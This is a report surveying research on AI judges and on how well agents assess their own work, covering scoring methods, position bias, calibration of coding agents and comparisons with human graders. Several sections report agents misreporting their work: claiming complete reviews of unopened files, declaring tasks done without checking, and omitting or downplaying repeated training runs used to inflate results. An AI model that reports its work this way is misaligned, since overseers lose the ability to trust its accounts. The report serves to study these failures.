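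This method needs access to the probabilities, which GPT-4 did not provide at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it write 20 scores and used how often each score appeared in place of its probability. Two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s would again give 4.2. With the probabilities in the first example, single scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, so an average of 20 has a standard error of 0.6 / √20, or about 0.13.

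Expected scores can be only slightly better than written scores. On news summaries, GPT-4's expected scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.502 for its written scores. In Girrbach and colleagues' later comparison, expected scores raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at identifying the better of two responses from 76% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. The method failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because Prometheus didn't follow the instruction to write only a number.

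An expected score can also hide a split in the model's probabilities. If half the probability is on 1 and half on 5, the expected score is 3, which the model would never write. And if the agent reasons before it scores, the probabilities depend on that reasoning. Most of the probability may fall on one score even when a second attempt would lead to a different one.

### Asking whether the answer is true

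*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) asks a model for a verdict on its answer and uses the verdict's probability as the score. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability it puts on A is called P(True). If the model puts 0.63 on A, 0.27 on B and the rest on other tokens, rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a P(True) of 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70.

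Like the expected score, P(True) requires token probabilities, and it also requires an answer that is either right or wrong. But the number has a definite meaning, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and one can check its calibration.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on discrimination. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question also helped with short answers, but less with code and long solutions. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify than a model's own, possibly because a model tends to give answers it already rates as plausible.

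Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback had badly calibrated probabilities, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5. A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.76.

Girrbach and colleagues adapted the method to open-ended work by asking whether a response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of the scores were close to 0 or 1. Phi-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with graded ratings, compared with 0.59 when it wrote a score from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no question suits a trivia answer better than a rent report, which can be good in some ways and bad in others.

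### Adding up a checklist

An agent with a rubric can mark each criterion and combine the marks. Suppose the rubric for the rent report gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, the explanation of causes 0.3 and clear writing 0.2. The agent gives full marks for accuracy, half marks for the explanation and none for the writing:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

A rubric can also include a condition that overrides everything else. For example, the score might be zero if the agent never finished the report. The score also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the same marks would give 0.5.

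The total is only as reliable as the individual marks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell if a piece of agent work meets a single criterion. Of its 2,458 cases, 1,615 involved research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and 843 involved full records of coding agents at work, which averaged 49,400. Two groups of people independently marked each criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, and Peng and colleagues settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

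Researchers measured 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. People had marked 698 of the 843 coding criteria as met, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
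| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators, with error rates of 5.3% on research reports and 10.6% on coding runs. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than much real grading because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous, depended on taste or combined several conditions. The charity's rubric might include all three kinds.

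Judges erred in particular by accepting partial evidence and by adding requirements of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made the first mistake when it passed a report on a criterion that required all its information to date from 2019 to 2023. The report gave that period as its scope but also used older evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 made the second when it failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources, because the answer didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding runs.

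Marking several criteria at once is cheaper but can be much less accurate. On coding runs, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested was less accurate with four or five criteria in one prompt, and GLM-5.1's accuracy fell by 35 points with five. The effect on research reports was smaller and less consistent. The prompt's wording also affected accuracy. Telling judges to pass a criterion only when the evidence was explicit and complete raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding runs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

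Taking the majority of repeated marks helped a little, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. But a majority vote can't correct a mistake that a judge makes most of the time. For about a fifth of the coding criteria, GPT-OSS-120B gave the wrong mark in most of nine attempts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, likewise concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

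Splitting a judgement into criteria gives the agent narrower questions and lets a reader see where the score came from. But the criteria or weights can be badly chosen, and individual marks can be wrong. If each mark has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a 20-item checklist will contain one wrong mark on average, and all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. Some wrong marks change the score more than others. In the example above, wrongly giving full marks for writing raises the score from 0.65 to 0.85, while wrongly treating an unfinished report as complete raises it from 0 to 0.65. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but if the judge is consistently lenient, its mistakes add up.

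Scores can also bunch together when a model grades against a checklist. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model used detailed rubrics to grade learning activities produced by several AI systems. All the systems scored near the maximum on several criteria, and every gap between them was less than 7% of the scale. Expert teachers' numerical ratings were inconclusive too, but their written comments distinguished the systems more clearly.

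### Comparing two drafts

An agent with two drafts can decide which is better without deciding how good either one is, and this can help a weak judge a great deal. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B graded essays. The model's agreement with the reference grades, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.021 when it scored essays one at a time and 0.633 when it compared them in pairs.

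The simplest score is a win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. A draft that wins six comparisons out of ten, ties two and loses two has a win rate of (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.7. Because a win rate depends on the opponents, rankings often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each draft a strength s and sets the probability that draft i beats draft j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). If A beats B three times out of four, A is three times as strong as B. If B beats C two times out of three, B is twice as strong as C. A is then six times as strong as C and should beat it 6/7 of the time (about 86%). If A wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit, so *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, uses only the ranking in such cases.

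The order of the drafts can decide the winner. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% for a judge choosing at random.

Some models have much less position bias. Norman and colleagues found that the win rate of the answer shown first was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points away for Qwen 3 8B. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the language models from 2026 had no position bias and repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts.

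A model's bias toward the first or second answer can change direction with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected the same model's verdict on 329 pairs of news summaries, and the model chose whichever summary came second in 273 of them.

A common precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and count the result only if the same draft wins twice. Five drafts make ten pairs, so this takes 20 judgements. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference on 47% to 51% of the pairs where the verdict flipped when the order changed, and on 60% to 69% of the rest. Discarding the flipped pairs therefore removes verdicts that are close to chance, but 31% to 40% of the remaining verdicts still disagree with the reference. Even a draft that wins in both orders may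 not be good enough to use, since one draft of the rent report can beat another when both leave out wages.

### What an undefined 8 means

Nobody told the charity's agent what a report worth 8 out of 10 looks like. The 8 is not an 80% chance that the report is right, because nobody has defined what would count as right. It also doesn't mean that the report meets 80% of some list of criteria or is better than 80% of rent reports, because the agent calculated neither figure.

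The charity learns less from the 8 if the agent gives high scores freely. Suppose half of the agent's reports are good, and it gives at least an 8 to 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A score of 8 or more then raises the chance that a report is good from 50% to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or 56%. A lower score reduces it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. So when most scores are high, a low score is more informative than a high one.

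The charity could make the number clearer by defining points on the scale. The judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for instance, had guidance for each of five bands between 0 and 100. For the rent report, an 8 could mean that every figure matches its source and the report omits only minor causes. A housing economist could check both. Without such definitions, the 8 is most useful when compared with other scores the same agent gave on the same scale with the same prompt. If the agent gave an earlier draft a 6, that is some evidence that the report improved, but a 6 from a different model would be little evidence of which report was better.

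## Can agents tell whether their own work succeeded?

A software team can check its agent's estimates, unlike the housing charity, where nobody has defined what the agent's 8 means. If an agent puts an 80% chance on its bug fix working, the team can run tests that the agent never saw to see whether it does. After many fixes, the team can also measure how overconfident the estimates are and how well they separate the fixes that work from those that fail. Most of the evidence on whether agents recognise their own failures therefore comes from programming.

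### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing code repository and tests check whether the change works. The tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt could take roughly 15 minutes. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. Other instances of these models then estimated the probability that each attempt would succeed.

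Both instances had the task description and read-only access to the repository, so neither could edit or run anything. The instance that made its estimate after the work also had the finished patch. In the table, the estimates before the work are the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
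| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Every average estimate was at least 34 points too high. Gemini's estimates before the work varied so little that they could barely distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

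The estimates made after the work were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Even the highest AUROC, GPT's 0.58, was only slightly above chance (0.5), so a team that used GPT's estimates to choose which patches to review would do little better than choosing at random.

Discrimination was slightly better before the work than after it for all three models, even though they had more information afterward. None of these differences was statistically significant, because the sample had only 22 to 35 successes per model. GPT's 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help.

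In one case where a patch misled its reviewer, the task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was getting the exact name of a setting in the underlying Chromium software without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%. It noted that the patch added the new value and handled the relevant software version, and that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch leads the reviewer to focus on how plausible the code looks rather than how difficult the task is.

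Other kinds of information may be more useful. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks and varied how much they told them about the specialist software they needed, from nothing to a full recipe. More information improved calibration. But it also improved the results, and better results alone leave less room for overconfidence.

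Some agents' estimates separate successes from failures better than those in the table. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. With all three, confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, but the scores were still useful for ranking.

### Estimates during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had a separate instance follow each attempt and estimate its chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. A falling estimate could be a useful warning if it occurred mainly in attempts that were going wrong.

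The estimates mostly did not separate successes from failures, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell on 97% of its attempts, so a team that stopped an attempt whenever confidence fell would have stopped nearly all of them. It fell a little more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points). By the last check, Claude was 10 points underconfident, although the instance that reviewed its finished patches was 34 points overconfident. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the later two.

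In an earlier experiment, confidence moved the other way. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of repository problems. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of solving the task. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

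The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved how well it separated successes from failures. It then rose slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, and AUROC, which measures this separation, fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models could tell their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

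The two studies used different models and tasks, which may be why confidence fell in one and rose in the other. They also differed in who made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another instance to judge an unfinished attempt. A reviewer may rate an unfinished attempt poorly even if it is on course.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues had asked the reviewer whether the patch was correct. They then told it instead to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate.

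On a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, the patch was supposed to make a new identifier available in search results. It added one line to a list of default fields. The standard reviewer gave it 85%, because the line matched how the code handled similar identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer also read the function that prepares the response. That function didn't include the new field, so the response would omit the identifier even if the search found it. This reviewer gave the patch 25%, and it failed.

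The instruction to find bugs doesn't always work. On another task, the estimated chance of success was 72% before the work, 78% during it and 92% afterwards. The bug-finding reviewer dismissed its concerns as minor and still gave 85%, and that patch failed too. Over the whole sample, the share of failed attempts with an estimate of at least 70% dropped from 72% with the standard review to 45% with the bug-finding review. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

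A reviewer can lower its estimates without finding more of the real bugs. When most patches fail, subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves calibration, even if the reviewer has learned nothing about any particular patch. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by measuring separately how far the estimates fell for patches that succeeded and for patches that failed.

| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | Calibration error, standard → bug-finding | AUROC, standard → bug-finding |
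|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 42 → 30 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 66 → 53 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 37 → 24 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount whether or not the patch worked. A simple correction did better. Platt scaling takes tasks with known results and fits a curve that converts each stated estimate s into a probability:

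p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a × s + b)])

The fitting procedure chooses a and b to match the results as closely as possible. It cut the calibration error of GPT's standard reviews from 42 points to 1, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. It didn't make the estimates better at identifying bad patches, because a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order.

Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, so searching for bugs seems to have given them some real information. However, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so both could be due to chance.

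Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work. This reduced the calibration error to 32 points for GPT and 31 for Claude, which was better than the standard review but worse than the bug-finding one. Agreement between the models was not a reliable sign that they were right. Before the work, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

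### Self-preference and hard tasks

Self-preference does not seem to fully explain the overconfidence, even though each model was reviewing patches written by the same model. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, and only GPT favored its own. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

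Some of GPT's preference for its own patches may have been justified, because they had succeeded more often in the full sample. But even its 51% estimate for Gemini's patches was far above their overall success rate of 22%. Reviewers were too confident in both models' patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

Another objection is that the tasks were too hard. An agent that always estimates a 60% chance of success, whatever the task, will look 38 points overconfident if it succeeds on 22% of tasks and 20 points underconfident if it succeeds on 80%. The gap therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers choose, and Kaddour and colleagues chose hard ones. The objection doesn't explain the low AUROC, however, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of tasks that succeed.

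Barkan and colleagues' other experiments help test the objection. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before attempting them. All overestimated their success rate, although most were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the problem before making its estimate.

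In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, choosing each so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve it. The model earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. It estimated its chances, then accepted or declined each contract. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result, which stayed in the conversation.

Every model's average estimate was above 50% on the first contract. That may have been a reasonable mistake, since the models didn't know that the researchers had balanced the tasks. But their average estimates were still above 50% on the ninth contract, when they had up to eight earlier results to consider. Low success rates can exaggerate overconfidence, but the models were overconfident here even though their success rates weren't low.

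The error also affected the models' decisions. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects to earn $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 from a contract whose true expected value is zero. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so models with inflated estimates accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and earned more, although its estimates fell only slightly and it became no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

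*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the actual state of the system afterwards. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration, so task difficulty can't fully explain why agents make false claims.

### Models released since mid-2026

The gap between estimates and results has narrowed for newer models in some tests, and one model underrates its work. But newer models are still poor at recognising their own failures. Nobody seems to have directly repeated Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with these models, so the evidence comes from studies with different tasks and questions.

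*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild computer programs from scratch, using only the compiled program and its documentation. The agents then predicted their score from 0 to 100, and hidden tests determined their actual score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from the first half of 2026, scored 65.1% and 60.5% on average and overestimated their scores by about 20 points. Their predictions had little relation to their actual scores on individual programs.

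The researchers then tested two newer models, asking each to predict its score in a separate message after it finished the work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.0% and consistently overestimated its score, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.8% and usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

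Opus 5's underestimates are weaker evidence than they seem that it can judge its own work. Its average score was 96.8%, so it could have overestimated by at most 3.2 points on average, and a model that always predicted about 85% would show the same pattern. Predictions were still far too high when the work went badly. On one program, php-src, both newer models predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

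Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a larger test with equal numbers of correct and wrong implementations, which removes the problem of low success rates. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, these reviewers could write and run tests.

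The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5.5 was the best, at about 58%. Opus 5.5 and six other models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

The GPT models judged their own code less strictly. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong ones. They were also much less likely to reject correct implementations when they had written them. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. Self-preference may matter more in some newer models than Kaddour and colleagues' small test suggested. But it can't explain most of the errors, since the lenient reviewers accepted most wrong implementations whichever model had written them.

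Running tests didn't solve the problem, because a reviewer's own tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of the pairs. An agent that misunderstands a request can easily write a test with the same misunderstanding. It also tends to fix the mistakes it notices before submitting, so the ones that remain are those it is least likely to see. Cuadron and Gupta found that these mistakes affect later work. When agents handled 20 requests in a row on the same code, a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

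### Failing to check

Sometimes the agent already has the evidence that it failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested robot control by agents running in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The Claude Code agents claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of their failed attempts, and the Codex agents in 70.9%. Using only the last camera images each agent had received before making a false claim, a fresh judge recognised 70.2% of these failures for Claude Code and 80.9% for Codex. The agents usually made the claim without looking at the scene again.

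Web agents can make the same mistake. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers made the site send a false confirmation. The agent reported the task complete without opening the order page, which would have shown whether the return had gone through.

Some agents falsely claim success far less often than those in *RUIBench*. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave three robot-control agents 75 attempts each and told them to end each attempt by explicitly claiming success or failure. They wrongly claimed success on 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. The reported counts imply that claims of success were correct 95% of the time for the first agent and 73% for each of the other two. Asking for an explicit verdict may have reduced false claims, but the robots and tasks also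 differed, so the comparison can't establish that.

Agents also misreport how much of the work they did, even though they could check their own records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. All the files fit within the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

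By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25. Claude Fable 5 made the false claim in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

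## How far do self-assessments agree with human judgement on open-ended work?

Smyth and colleagues could check the agents' claims against their logs, which record actions such as opening a file. But no log shows whether the housing charity's report deserves an 8. The best available standard for that is the opinion of people who know about housing and, ideally, don't know who wrote the report.

In most studies that compare self-assessments with human judgement, models rate their own open-ended work more highly than people do. They also tend to agree with people less than people agree with one another. But there is less evidence than there is for code. Few studies test this directly by having a model grade its own work and people grade the same work blind. More often, researchers have a model grade other models' work, or compare an agent's claims about its work with experts' opinions of it.

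### Feedback for students

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests. Students in an introductory Python course read short pieces of code and described in plain English what the code did. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 of the 90 answers, and OpenAI's o1, a leading model in late 2024, wrote feedback on all 90. The feedback was meant to nudge the student toward a better answer without giving it away.

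Three of the researchers scored all 360 pieces of feedback without knowing which came from the model. They gave 0 to 2 points on each of five criteria and used the median of their scores. Then o1 scored the same pieces with the same rubric. Its prompt contained the code, the student's answer and the feedback, but nothing about who wrote it.

People gave o1's feedback an average of 8.50 out of 10 and the teaching assistants' feedback 7.91, and only two of the nine assistants scored higher than o1. The model exaggerated this difference by scoring its own feedback higher than people did and the assistants' feedback lower. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score, as one might for a judge that overrates everything, would not correct o1's scores, because those it gave the assistants were already too low.

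The model also disagreed with people about the assistants. People gave one assistant's feedback 9.63 and another's 7.03, but o1 rated the two about equally. It also preferred the assistant with 7.03 to one that people had scored at 8.67. Since o1 had written none of this feedback, a preference for its own work can't explain these errors. It seems to have weighed the qualities of good feedback differently from the researchers, even though it had a detailed rubric.

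Agreement varied by criterion. The table gives the range of kappas across pairs of raters, using a version of kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more heavily.

| Criterion | Between two people | Between o1 and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what the student got right | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| Identifies a mistake | 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Gives useful guidance | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
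| Doesn't reveal the answer | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.63 |
| Sounds conversational | 0.24 to 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Total score | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

The model agreed most closely with people on whether the feedback revealed the answer, perhaps because a judge can check this by comparing the feedback with the example answers in the prompt. The low kappas for conversational tone are misleading, because any two raters gave the same score more than 90% of the time. Nearly all the feedback got full marks, so raters would often have agreed by chance, which lowers kappa.

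The people had an advantage because they had practised on three batches of 20 pieces and discussed their disagreements after each batch, while the model got only the written rubric. But the charity's agent doesn't even have a rubric, and o1 had written its feedback under instructions that closely matched the criteria. Chen and colleagues also used a model that is now about two years old, so current models may be more or less biased than it was.

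They cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 judged feedback that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model from the same family, had written for 150 requests for programming help. GPT-4 too was more generous than the human experts, and its kappas with them ranged from 0.22 to 0.48.

### Office work at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested newer models on tasks its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a round with six models. Epoch staff graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work.

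This is close to the charity's situation, because the tasks were real and the models are among the strongest available. But a preference between two pieces of work doesn't show how inflated a score out of 10 would be. "Better" also means better by a standard that Epoch's own staff wrote and applied.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report could easily miss the error, and so could the agent if it graded the report without going back to the setup.

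The models also had trouble with design. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model's chart was cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer's was simple. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. The Anthropic engineer who worked on visual design reported that agents praised their own mediocre designs.

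A favourable self-assessment is sometimes right. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on its first try.

### Claims about research results

An agent also judges its work implicitly when it reports what the work achieved. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared such claims with experts' checks. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to further train a language model than a strong existing method. The existing method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the recent paper describing SDPO.

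Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out changes that the task didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%. Yet both agents implied in their reports that they had succeeded. They described their new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had built on.

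Both had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Suppose a method has no effect and its test score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. An agent that reports only that run will seem to have found an improvement.

The agents' transcripts suggest that poor judgement only partly explains this. Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some of them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the reports were more favourable than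 the reasoning that preceded them. Comparing only an agent's final report with an expert's opinion can therefore make the agent's judgement look worse than it is, when the larger problem is its reporting.

Newer models had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial copy of SDPO, which it had probably seen in training, but it didn't mention this. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main new idea, though that change contributed little to the score.

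### An agent that rejected its own papers

In another experiment, research agents judged their own work as harshly as experts did. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days to produce a paper worthy of a top AI conference, with $3,000 for calls to the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

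The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get their drafts reviewed along the way by a subagent (another instance that the agent starts itself) and by outside AI review tools. Across dozens of rounds of revision, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews also identified many of the problems that the authors later raised. This evidence compares verdicts and complaints rather than scores, and with only two papers, a correlation between scores would mean little.

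The instructions may explain some of the harshness. The agents asked for reviews by the standard of a top conference, where rejection is normal, while the charity asked for a number without setting a standard. But neither agent wrote a good paper, so the experiment can't show whether the self-review would have recognised one. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have agreed with the authors about both papers.

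The harsh reviews didn't lead to good papers either. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the money for model calls unspent, although the papers didn't meet the agents' own standard for success. They also presented negative results from small datasets as substantive findings. In each run, the self-assessment in the reviews was therefore more critical than the one in the paper.

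The authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures.

### Judging work by other models

Studies in which models grade other models' work are less direct evidence, but they can show whether a model shares people's idea of quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements and pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. Models had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

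Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77%. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.

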